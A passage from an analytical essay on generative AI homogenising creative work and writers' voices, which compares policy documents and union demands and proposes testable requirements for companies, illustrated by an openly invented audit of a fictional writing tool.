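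An inspector would also need to know which changes in writing to look for. In van Nuenen's experiment, AI rewriting made vocabulary more varied but made the stories more alike in most other ways. An inspector who checked only for shrinking vocabulary would have found no problem with any of the three models. Xanthaki writes that AI leads to a smaller active vocabulary, simpler sentences and more uniform style, but she is discussing translation, where this may be true.

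Xanthaki's example of imitation is people using ChatGPT to redo photographs in the style of the animator Hayao Miyazaki, who has long opposed AI. Her recommendations would give artists more control over the use of their works in AI training and would restrict digital copies of a performer's voice or likeness, but they include no direct rule against imitating the way someone draws.

### Consent, credit and compensation

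Creative workers often sum up their demands as the "3 Cs" of consent, credit and compensation. Monica Boța-Moisin coined the phrase in 2017 for the protection of Indigenous peoples' cultural property. Applied to AI, it means a company should ask people before training a model on their work, acknowledge their contribution, and pay or otherwise reward them.

In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 creative workers (seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers) for about an hour each about what they thought of these demands. They recruited participants through personal contacts and the freelancing website Fiverr. The participants' average age was under 29 and most lived in richer countries, so the interviews are more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

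Almost everyone Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted companies to ask for consent, but they found two weaknesses in relying on it. First, people decide based on what AI can do at the time. One software engineer was fairly comfortable with a model learning from his code because the tools weren't very powerful yet, but said he would be much more reluctant if they began to threaten his job prospects. Second, employees may be unable to refuse. Another engineer said his company owned his code and could do whatever it wanted with it. Kyi and colleagues therefore recommend asking again as the technology changes, protecting people who refuse, and considering collective consent through bodies such as works councils.

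The interviewees disagreed about credit. Some wanted it, while others thought they weren't famous enough for credit to matter or that it belonged to their employer. A few objected to having their names attached to a model because they couldn't control what people would make with it. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group used images from a model trained on his work.

All 20 wanted compensation. Many employees felt their salary covered it while they stayed in the job, but wanted more if the company kept using their work after they left. They were also more protective of personal projects than of work they had made for an employer, and money might not be enough for those projects.

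A company could meet all 3 Cs without reducing sameness. Suppose our illustrator with the heavy black line agrees to license her work to an image generator, which displays her name and pays her for every cover. If ninety novelists then order her style, she has little to complain about, but their covers look as alike as if they were all glossy. The 3 Cs also don't help a blogger whose posts lose their rhythm in an AI rewrite, because the blogger objects to what the tool did to the text, not to how the company trained it.

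One artist in Kyi and colleagues' study worried about "everything looking the same". They discuss this as one of the changes to creative work that AI governance cannot address. That seems too pessimistic, since training methods such as DARLING have already made some models' answers more varied, and a guideline could at least recommend that developers try them.

### What British freelancers and their unions want

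*Crafting Responsive Assessments of AI and Tech-Impacted Futures*, a report by CREAATIF, contains the most detailed set of demands. CREAATIF, a British project, surveyed or held workshops with 335 freelancers, including performers, writers, musicians, technicians and translators. The Alan Turing Institute ran the project with Queen Mary University of London, the Institute for the Future of Work, and four unions: the Society of Authors, the Musicians' Union, Equity and Bectu.

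CREAATIF names "loss of collective novelty through homogenisation" as a harm to society. In its account, reliance on a few large models makes work uniform, and that work then becomes training data for later models. But most of its recommendations concern pay, contracts and transparency. Those most relevant to homogenisation include quotas for human-made work, funding for live performance and community art, and regular periods of work without AI to maintain people's skills.

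*Creative Industries and GenAI* (2025), a policy brief by the Institute for the Future of Work from the same project, also calls for minimum quotas of human input in work that people and AI make together. An auditor could check such a quota once somebody had set a figure, but whether it would make the work more varied depends on what counts as input. If comments on the AI's drafts counted, a studio could meet the quota by paying someone to write them. When researchers divided story writing into steps, commenting on the AI's drafts was the one human role that added almost no variety.

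CREAATIF makes stronger proposals on style. It recommends a UK law against replicating a creator's signature style without permission, along with licensing schemes and technical safeguards in AI tools to protect living artists. The law would be binding, but it would be difficult to define a style. In the meantime, CREAATIF recommends that artists use Glaze and Nightshade. Xanthaki agrees that artists have resorted to such tools because they lack legal protection, but thinks the tools "cannot be the way forward".

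The project's own publication shows how hard it is to apply the principle of consent strictly. Its designers made the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a small add-on, trained on photographs from nights out at a London club, that gave them a smoky, brightly coloured style. But Stable Diffusion itself was trained on an enormous number of pictures gathered from the web, and most of the people who made them were never asked for their consent.

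### Contracts, terms of service and house rules

Unions can turn some of these demands into enforceable terms. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, the Writers Guild of America's five-month strike in 2023 won writers payment for reuse of their material, rules on AI in the writing process, and a right to refuse the use of their work for training. These terms bind only the companies that signed the agreement, so they don't cover an amateur novelist who writes with a chatbot at home.

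Other unions are still asking for changes in the law. According to the same brief, Equity, the performers' union, wants new rights over a person's identity and likeness. Bectu, the union for behind-the-scenes workers, and the Trades Union Congress want companies to get permission before mining creative work for commercial use.

Where there is no union contract, a company's terms of service may matter more than any international guideline. Kaila's *Critical Explorations on the Socio-Ethical Implications of Creative AI for Artists* describes a study of ten services that imitate singing voices, which compares the terms of those that present themselves as fair to singers with the terms of five others. Kaila says EU law has no solid mechanism for protecting the human voice, which leaves singers relying heavily on the terms these companies offer.

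Most of the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed said that the company, publisher or platform they worked with had no strategy for governing generative AI. But one writer had submitted work to a small magazine that banned all AI material. She thought small magazines were stricter partly because their volunteers had little time. A complete ban is simple to state, but editors still have to detect the AI text.

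A ban on naming living artists in prompts for an image generator would also be simple to state and to test. But users could get round it by describing the illustrator's heavy black line, tilted horizons and absence of faces without naming her, and the tool would pass the test while still imitating her.

### Nine questions for people who build music tools

Some guidance is meant to change how developers think before release. *Ethically Aligned Stakeholder Elicitation (EASE)* (Kaila, Jääskeläinen and Holzapfel, 2023) presents a workshop for teams that build creative AI.

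The team first chooses one of its own projects and answers nine "who" or "whose" questions, such as who provides the data, whose permission the team needs, who will use the product, and who could be harmed by accident. The team writes each person or group on a card, then places the cards on a grid showing how much power each person or group has over the project and how much interest in the outcome. The team mainly discusses those with a strong interest and either the most power or very little, and ends with possible actions.

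In 2022, Kaila and colleagues tested EASE with 17 people from six academic teams working on music AI. The workshops took about 90 minutes, and each team identified between 9 and 30 groups. One team had not thought of its users until the fifth question, which was about them. Two teams thought of artists whose styles were rare in the training data, so the tool might work badly for them.

The teams had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most developers. Members of one team said they felt "on a different planet". In small teams with a strong hierarchy, such as a supervisor and a doctoral student, people tended to converge on one view. Kaila and colleagues say they don't know whether the plans led the teams to change their tools.

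None of the nine questions is about whether users' music will start to sound alike. A team could raise this under the question about accidental harm, but that question's prompts cover problems such as discrimination, privacy and unfair exclusion. The method may also make the problem easy to miss, because it focuses on particular groups who gain or lose, while a loss of variety affects every listener slightly.

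### How the documents compare

| Document | Works growing alike | Loss of a user's voice | Imitation of artists | What could be tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation (culture chapter) | Diverse supply of culture | Dialects, not individuals | Rights in works used for training | Whether governments report |
| Council of Europe | Diverse supply, through competition law | Not addressed | Rights in works used for training | No measure of diversity |
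| Xanthaki | Named as a harm | Uniform language, not individuals | Training, voices and likenesses | Mixed teams, impact assessments |
| CREAATIF | Named as a harm | Loss of skills, not of style | Law against copying a signature style | Labels, and quotas once someone sets a figure |
| Kyi and colleagues | One interviewee's worry | Not addressed | Consent, credit and payment for training | Whether a company asked and paid |
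| Kaila and colleagues (EASE) | Not asked about | Not asked about | Helps teams identify affected artists | Whether a team held the workshop |

None of the six documents protects a person whose AI assistant changes how they write. Two name sameness as a harm, but neither proposes a way to measure it. Nearly all the testable requirements in the table concern how a company behaves rather than what its tool produces. A company could ask artists for permission, pay them, label its output, hire a mixed team and hold the workshop, and still sell a tool that gives ten writers the same plot.

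Timing may explain part of the gap, since most of the experiments on lost voice appeared in 2026, after all six documents. Another likely reason is that the people consulted were mainly worried about companies taking their work or their jobs. Many of them probably use AI writing assistants too, but nobody consulted them as users. The table leaves out AI companies' own policies on how their models should behave, so it can't show whether those have the same gap.

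### Why an AI label doesn't show whether a voice survived

Labels are among the most popular proposals. Xanthaki calls for common standards for identifying AI-generated content. CREAATIF recommends mandatory labels for this content, "human-made" labels for other work, and C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. Labels would help people like one illustrator in Kyi and colleagues' study, who pays for image libraries to find inspiration and loses time sorting through AI pictures that pass for human work.

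A label such as "AI-assisted" describes how someone made a text, but judging whether the text keeps the author's voice requires comparing it with their other writing. Suppose three bloggers use the same assistant. The first has it correct her spelling, the second has it rewrite his whole post, and the third asks it for a subject and then writes every sentence herself. All three posts would carry the same label. The first blogger has probably kept most of her voice and the second has probably lost much of his, since Malik and Awan found that correcting grammar does far less damage than a full rewrite. The third has kept her voice but may have chosen the same subject as hundreds of other people.

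A more detailed label, such as "AI corrected the grammar", would be more useful but could still mislead. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku to revise a student's essay for grammar, it reversed the student's point about self-driving cars. A label can accurately describe what the writer asked for and still omit what the model changed. To check whether the finished text keeps the author's voice, someone has to compare it with the draft or with the author's earlier work, and usually only the author has both.

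## What should a guideline require, and what speaks against it?

A guideline should require companies to test how alike their users' work becomes, to show users what a tool changes in their writing, and to ask living artists before advertising their styles. The evidence doesn't support banning work that is too similar or giving anyone ownership of a style. The moral case and the objections differ for each of the three harms.

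### Why writers who each gain can all lose

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* describes a social dilemma in which each person does best by acting one way, but everyone is worse off if they all act that way.

Suppose ten writers send lighthouse stories to the same magazine, and each story is worth 10 points to its writer. An AI tool adds 2 points by improving the story. But each writer who uses the tool makes the magazine duller, which takes 0.3 points from each of the ten writers.

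| | You use the tool | You don't |
|---|---|---|
| None of the other nine uses it | 11.7 | 10 |
| All of the other nine use it | 9 | 7.3 |

Each writer gains 1.7 points by using the tool, whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each ends up with 9 points, compared with 10 if none of them did, and a writer who then stops alone drops to 7.3.

This result depends on which writers sameness harms. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, assume that it harms only those who use the same model, because their work overlaps. A writer who avoids the tool then keeps her 10 points. If each user loses 0.3 points for every other user, seven of the ten writers adopt the tool, and an eighth would lose by joining them. No writer is worse off than before, but readers are. The seven users gain only 0.2 points each, because sameness cancels nearly all of the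 tool's benefit.

Azad and Baten's own formula for the cost to a user is

$$C = \gamma\left(1 - e^{-X\Delta}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is how much the writer values standing out, $X$ is the number of other people using the model, and $\Delta$ is how much more alike the model's outputs are than unaided people's work. For smartphone slogans by GPT-5.4, $\Delta$ was 0.331. With that figure, one other user reduces the value of standing out by 28 per cent, and ten others reduce it by 96 per cent. These reductions are probably too high, because the formula treats a difference in average similarity as the chance that one slogan removes another's value, although two slogans can be somewhat alike without either losing its value.

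Baumann and Akçay (2026) argue in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* that people gain by delegating work to AI now, but that later models will train on that work and lose diversity and accuracy.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated people who learn by copying the most skilled person. In one comparison, heavy AI use halved both the average copying error and the spread of results, while light use reduced the error by 20 per cent and the spread by 5 per cent. Heavy users did better at first, but light users overtook them after 18 generations because a wider spread occasionally produces someone exceptional. When people could freely copy one another's habits, heavy use still displaced light use. The researchers acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical validation,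 and its assumptions about spread largely determine the result. The model explains how free choice could fail to preserve variety, but it is not a forecast.

### Does varied writing help people think?

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion paper by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), argues that society needs varied language, viewpoints and reasoning to solve problems. People with different backgrounds use different methods, so a mixed group can find answers that any single method would miss. If billions of people adopt the phrasing and framing of a few similar models, society may lose some of these methods.

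The paper cites the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought that people could approach full knowledge of a subject only by hearing every variety of opinion on it. It also cites work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which groups of varied problem solvers outperformed groups of the most able ones. In one of its examples, Native American Menominee children often group animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to use biological categories. Someone trying to work out why the fish in a lake are dying might need both ways of grouping.

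This is a better argument for varied ideas than for varied prose. Hong and Page's result comes from a mathematical model in which people differ in how they search for solutions, not in how they write. Scientists write in a fairly uniform style and still disagree about a great deal. Sourati and colleagues also accept that too much variety makes it harder for people to coordinate.

People who never use AI may be affected too. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a University of Southern California article about the paper, Sourati says he would feel pressure to write like the people around him if their way of writing seemed more credible. If he is right, we can't defend sameness just by saying that everyone affected chose to use the tool.

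### Objections to regulating sameness

Culture may recover without help. In *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, a Chinese newspaper article, 刘 (2026) cites the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who points out that new cultures kept emerging on a small scale during globalisation, even as the number of languages fell. According to the article, more people now also deliberately avoid wording that sounds like AI. A paper Acerbi co-wrote (Brinkmann, 2023) describes image generators as adding to cultural variety. In *The Art of Mess in the AI Era*, the designer Millman (2026) expects that artists whose ideas are specific enough will resist the tools' defaults.

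*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that sameness within a field could eventually help creativity, because people can combine knowledge from different fields more easily once it has a standard form in each. But in the paper's argument, this benefit depends on how people use AI, so it is hardly a reason to leave the tools' design alone.

New variety doesn't necessarily replace what people have lost. New slang, for example, doesn't make up for the loss of a language. AI can also influence many places at once. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, cites a study by Juzek of news articles in 34 languages. The 20 words that AI most favours became more common in 26 of those languages, with an average increase of 15.1 per cent. Still, Acerbi's objection is a good reason to prefer rules that are easy to reverse, such as a duty to measure variety, which does little harm if the problem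 turns out to be temporary.

A second objection is that regulation could hurt the people AI helps most. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, the least creative writers' stories were rated up to 26.6 per cent better written and up to 22.6 per cent more enjoyable when the writers had access to five AI ideas. People writing in a second language may also want standard English because readers judge them for their mistakes. Sourati and colleagues accept that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak nonstandard dialects.

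But a tool can help these writers without making them all write the same thing. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o suggested Christmas to Indian writers as their favourite festival. Aditya Vashistha, one of the researchers, warns in The Star's *How AI tools can threaten cultural diversity* (2025) that people are starting to write like others. A tool can correct grammar without suggesting content, so a guideline can regulate a tool's suggestions and defaults without limiting anyone's access to help.

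The measurements are also uncertain. A regulator who had acted on Liu's original Reddit paper in August 2026 would have been regulating the length of comments. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised the evidence for an "Artificial Hivemind" but said they had not settled whether it is real. This uncertainty is a strong objection to fining a company because its outputs have a cosine similarity above 0.8, but a weaker objection to making the company compare people who use its tool with similar people who don't, check the lengths of their texts, and publish the results.

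### Voice and informed choice

The argument for protecting a user's voice rests on autonomy. People are free to write in any style they like, including a chatbot's, but they can't make that choice if they don't know what the tool is changing, and many don't. People who edited AI drafts thought the results represented their style as well as their unaided writing did, but a software analysis showed that the edited drafts were much closer to the AI's style.

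A writing tool can influence opinions as well as wording. The opinion paper by Sourati and colleagues describes an experiment in which people wrote with a model set up to favour or oppose social media. The writers tended to adopt the model's position, and a survey afterwards showed that their own opinions had shifted. The article by 刘 reports that such effects were still visible weeks later. Writers who don't know that the tool favours one side have little chance to resist its influence.

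However, many people don't want their own voice in everything they write. Someone complaining to a landlord may prefer to sound neutral, and a whistleblower may need to be unrecognisable. Sourati and colleagues reply to the privacy argument by pointing out that polished writing hides useful information. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease may leave out words such as "the", for example, and an assistant that restores them could hide an early sign of the illness. This may matter to doctors, but it doesn't justify keeping someone's voice in a text against their wishes.

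A better reply is that informed choice helps these users too. A whistleblower needs to know how much of her style remains after a rewrite, because it may still identify her. Malik and Awan's software could still recognise some authors from several rewritten posts. The tool should let her choose a neutral style but warn her that it may not make her anonymous.

### Imitation and fairness

The argument about imitation concerns fairness to the artist. Our illustrator who works in heavy black line has spent years building a reputation with buyers. A company that lists her name in a menu of styles uses that reputation to sell a substitute for her work, without asking or paying her. Most of the 600 people who rated stories in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* thought the creators whose work a model was trained on should receive compensation. That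 question was about training in general, but the unfairness seems clearer when a company advertises the artist by name.

The obvious objection is that styles are common property, which other artists need to be free to imitate. A narrower rule that covered the illustrator's name but not her style would avoid most of this problem. The company would need her permission to advertise "pictures in her style", but it could freely offer a setting called "heavy black line". She would still face much of the competition, because users could describe her work without naming her. Honest labels might help a little. Millman cites six experiments with 2,965 people, who valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even when the pictures were identical. But these responses may not predict what people will pay for a book cover.

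### Six proposed requirements

The following requirements are proposals drawn from the evidence. They aren't existing rules, and nobody has tested them together.

| Requirement | Who is responsible | Test | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure diversity across users before release | Company offering the tool | Compare the effective number of ideas with and without the tool | Good evidence of a small average effect, little on where to set a limit |
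| Make light edits the default | Company offering the tool | Give it drafts with a vague request and check that it corrects only errors | Good evidence that lighter edits preserve more voice, none on the default itself |
| Show users what changed | Company offering the tool | Plant changes of meaning and count how many users notice them | Weak, because nobody has tested it properly |
| Offer style personalisation as an option | Company offering the tool | Compare attribution accuracy with the feature on and off | One trial found a stronger feeling of ownership, but did not measure style |
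| Get consent before marketing a living artist's style | Company selling or advertising the style | Search menus and adverts for names, and ask to see the permissions | Good evidence that models can imitate authors, weak evidence on lost income |
| Give outside evaluators access | Model developer and tool company | Have an evaluator repeat the company's main results | Indirect, from errors that re-analysis has already found |

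Testing with real users is expensive, so a company could first screen the model by itself. Azad and Baten propose a ratio for this:

$$\rho = \frac{1 - \kappa_{\text{AI}}}{1 - \kappa_{\text{human}}}$$

Each $\kappa$ is the average similarity within a group of works, on a scale from 0 to 1. A ratio of 1 or more means the model's outputs are at least as varied as those of people working without AI on the same task.

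The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, slogans and uses for everyday objects. The ratio was below 1 for all nine combinations of model and task. About 50 outputs per task were enough, since the average similarity hardly changed between 40 and 50. Telling the model to take on a range of personalities raised the ratio in eight of the nine combinations, and for Claude's slogans it rose from 0.67 to 0.96.

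But the score depends heavily on the measure. The uses Claude suggested for objects scored 0.31 when the researchers compared embeddings, but about 0.72 when they counted how often two answers gave the same use. The screening also doesn't measure what users do with the model's suggestions. A company could use it to choose between ten versions of a tool, but should still test the best one with people.

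The light-edit default would cover fewer cases than its supporters might hope. In the story trial of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, only 3 per cent of requests were for light help such as fixing spelling and grammar, while 30 per cent were for whole drafts. The default matters most when someone pastes in their own text and types "improve this", because the tool would then correct the errors and offer a full rewrite as a separate choice. In the same trial, people who kept relatively little AI text wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. But they chose how much to keep, so this doesn't show that a default would have the same effect.

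Showing users what a tool changed could easily go wrong, and the opinion paper by Sourati and colleagues lists it as a question for future research. If the tool highlights every changed comma, users might miss the one sentence whose meaning it reversed, so it should show changes to claims separately. Developers should also test the display on users, since some people misread Khan and Wester's map of common answers.

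Personalisation should be optional because it requires samples of private writing and may keep people as they are. CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* reports social scientist Sandra Matz's warning that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences". A novelist whose tool has learned from her last three books may find it harder to write a different fourth one. She should be able to turn the feature off and delete her samples.

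The consent rule should cover menus, adverts, example prompts and models that a company has tuned on one artist's work and sells under her name. It wouldn't cover a user who types the artist's name privately, because the company hasn't advertised anything. Some artists will think this rule is too weak, and they may be right, but a wider rule would have to define a style.

The other requirements are more credible if outsiders can check the results. Researchers found the length problem in studies of sameness by re-analysing the data, and Schaeffer and colleagues could re-examine the time metaphors because they had the original answers. Malik and Awan have released their measure of lost voice as an open protocol, so outsiders can already repeat that test on any tool they can use. For a test of diversity across users, the company should share its method and, with the writers' permission, the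 finished works.

### A worked audit of an invented tool

Suppose a company wants to release Beacon, an imaginary tool that suggests plots and edits drafts. An auditor recruits 50 writers and collects ten earlier pieces by each. All the writers get the same brief, to write a story set in a lighthouse, and each writes two different stories of about 500 words, one with Beacon and one without. They write the stories two weeks apart, and the auditor randomly chooses half of the writers to use Beacon first.

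The auditor publishes the rules before anyone starts:

- The effective number of ideas with Beacon must be at least 80 per cent of the number without it.
- Attribution accuracy must fall by no more than 15 percentage points.
- If average length differs by more than 10 per cent, the auditor will repeat the attribution test on passages of equal length and use that result.
- Beacon passes a limit only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval meets it, and fails only if the whole interval misses it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

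Two readers who don't know which stories involved Beacon sort all 100 by their main idea. Software then tries to match each story to one of the 50 writers. The results below are invented.

| | Without Beacon | With Beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas | 25 | 16 |
| Stories using the most common idea | 6 | 14 |
| Effective number of ideas | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Average length in words | 500 | 560 |
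| Correct author, whole stories | 38 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Correct author, first 400 words | 37 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Beacon fails the diversity test. The effective number of ideas with the tool is 50 per cent of the number without it (confidence interval 37 to 66 per cent), so even the top of the interval is below the minimum of 80 per cent.

The attribution result is inconclusive, and the auditor needs more writing before deciding. Accuracy on whole stories falls from 76 to 66 per cent, but this 10-point drop may make the tool look better than it is, because the Beacon stories are 12 per cent longer and give the software more evidence of each writer's habits. On the first 400 words, accuracy falls from 74 to 60 per cent. That 14-point drop is just within the limit, but its confidence interval runs from about 2 to 26 points.

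The auditor should also compare only each writer's first story. Someone who used Beacon in the first round may remember its plots when writing alone in the second, which would make the unaided stories more alike and hide part of the tool's effect.

Under these rules, the company can't release Beacon in its current form. It could change how the tool suggests plots, perhaps by letting a random number generator choose between them, and repeat the audit with new writers. It couldn't lower the limit to 50 per cent after seeing the result.

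The 80 per cent limit is a judgement about how much variety the public should give up in return for help with writing. A tool with 100 million users might need a stricter limit than one with 200 users. Requiring 100 per cent would be too strict, because two groups of people working without AI would also differ by chance. Under the confidence-interval rule, even a harmless tool would rarely pass.

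The company might object that readers gave the Beacon stories higher ratings. That would be a good reason for a writer to use Beacon, but it wouldn't change the result of the audit. Higher ratings are consistent with the social dilemma, in which every writer who uses the tool has a better story.
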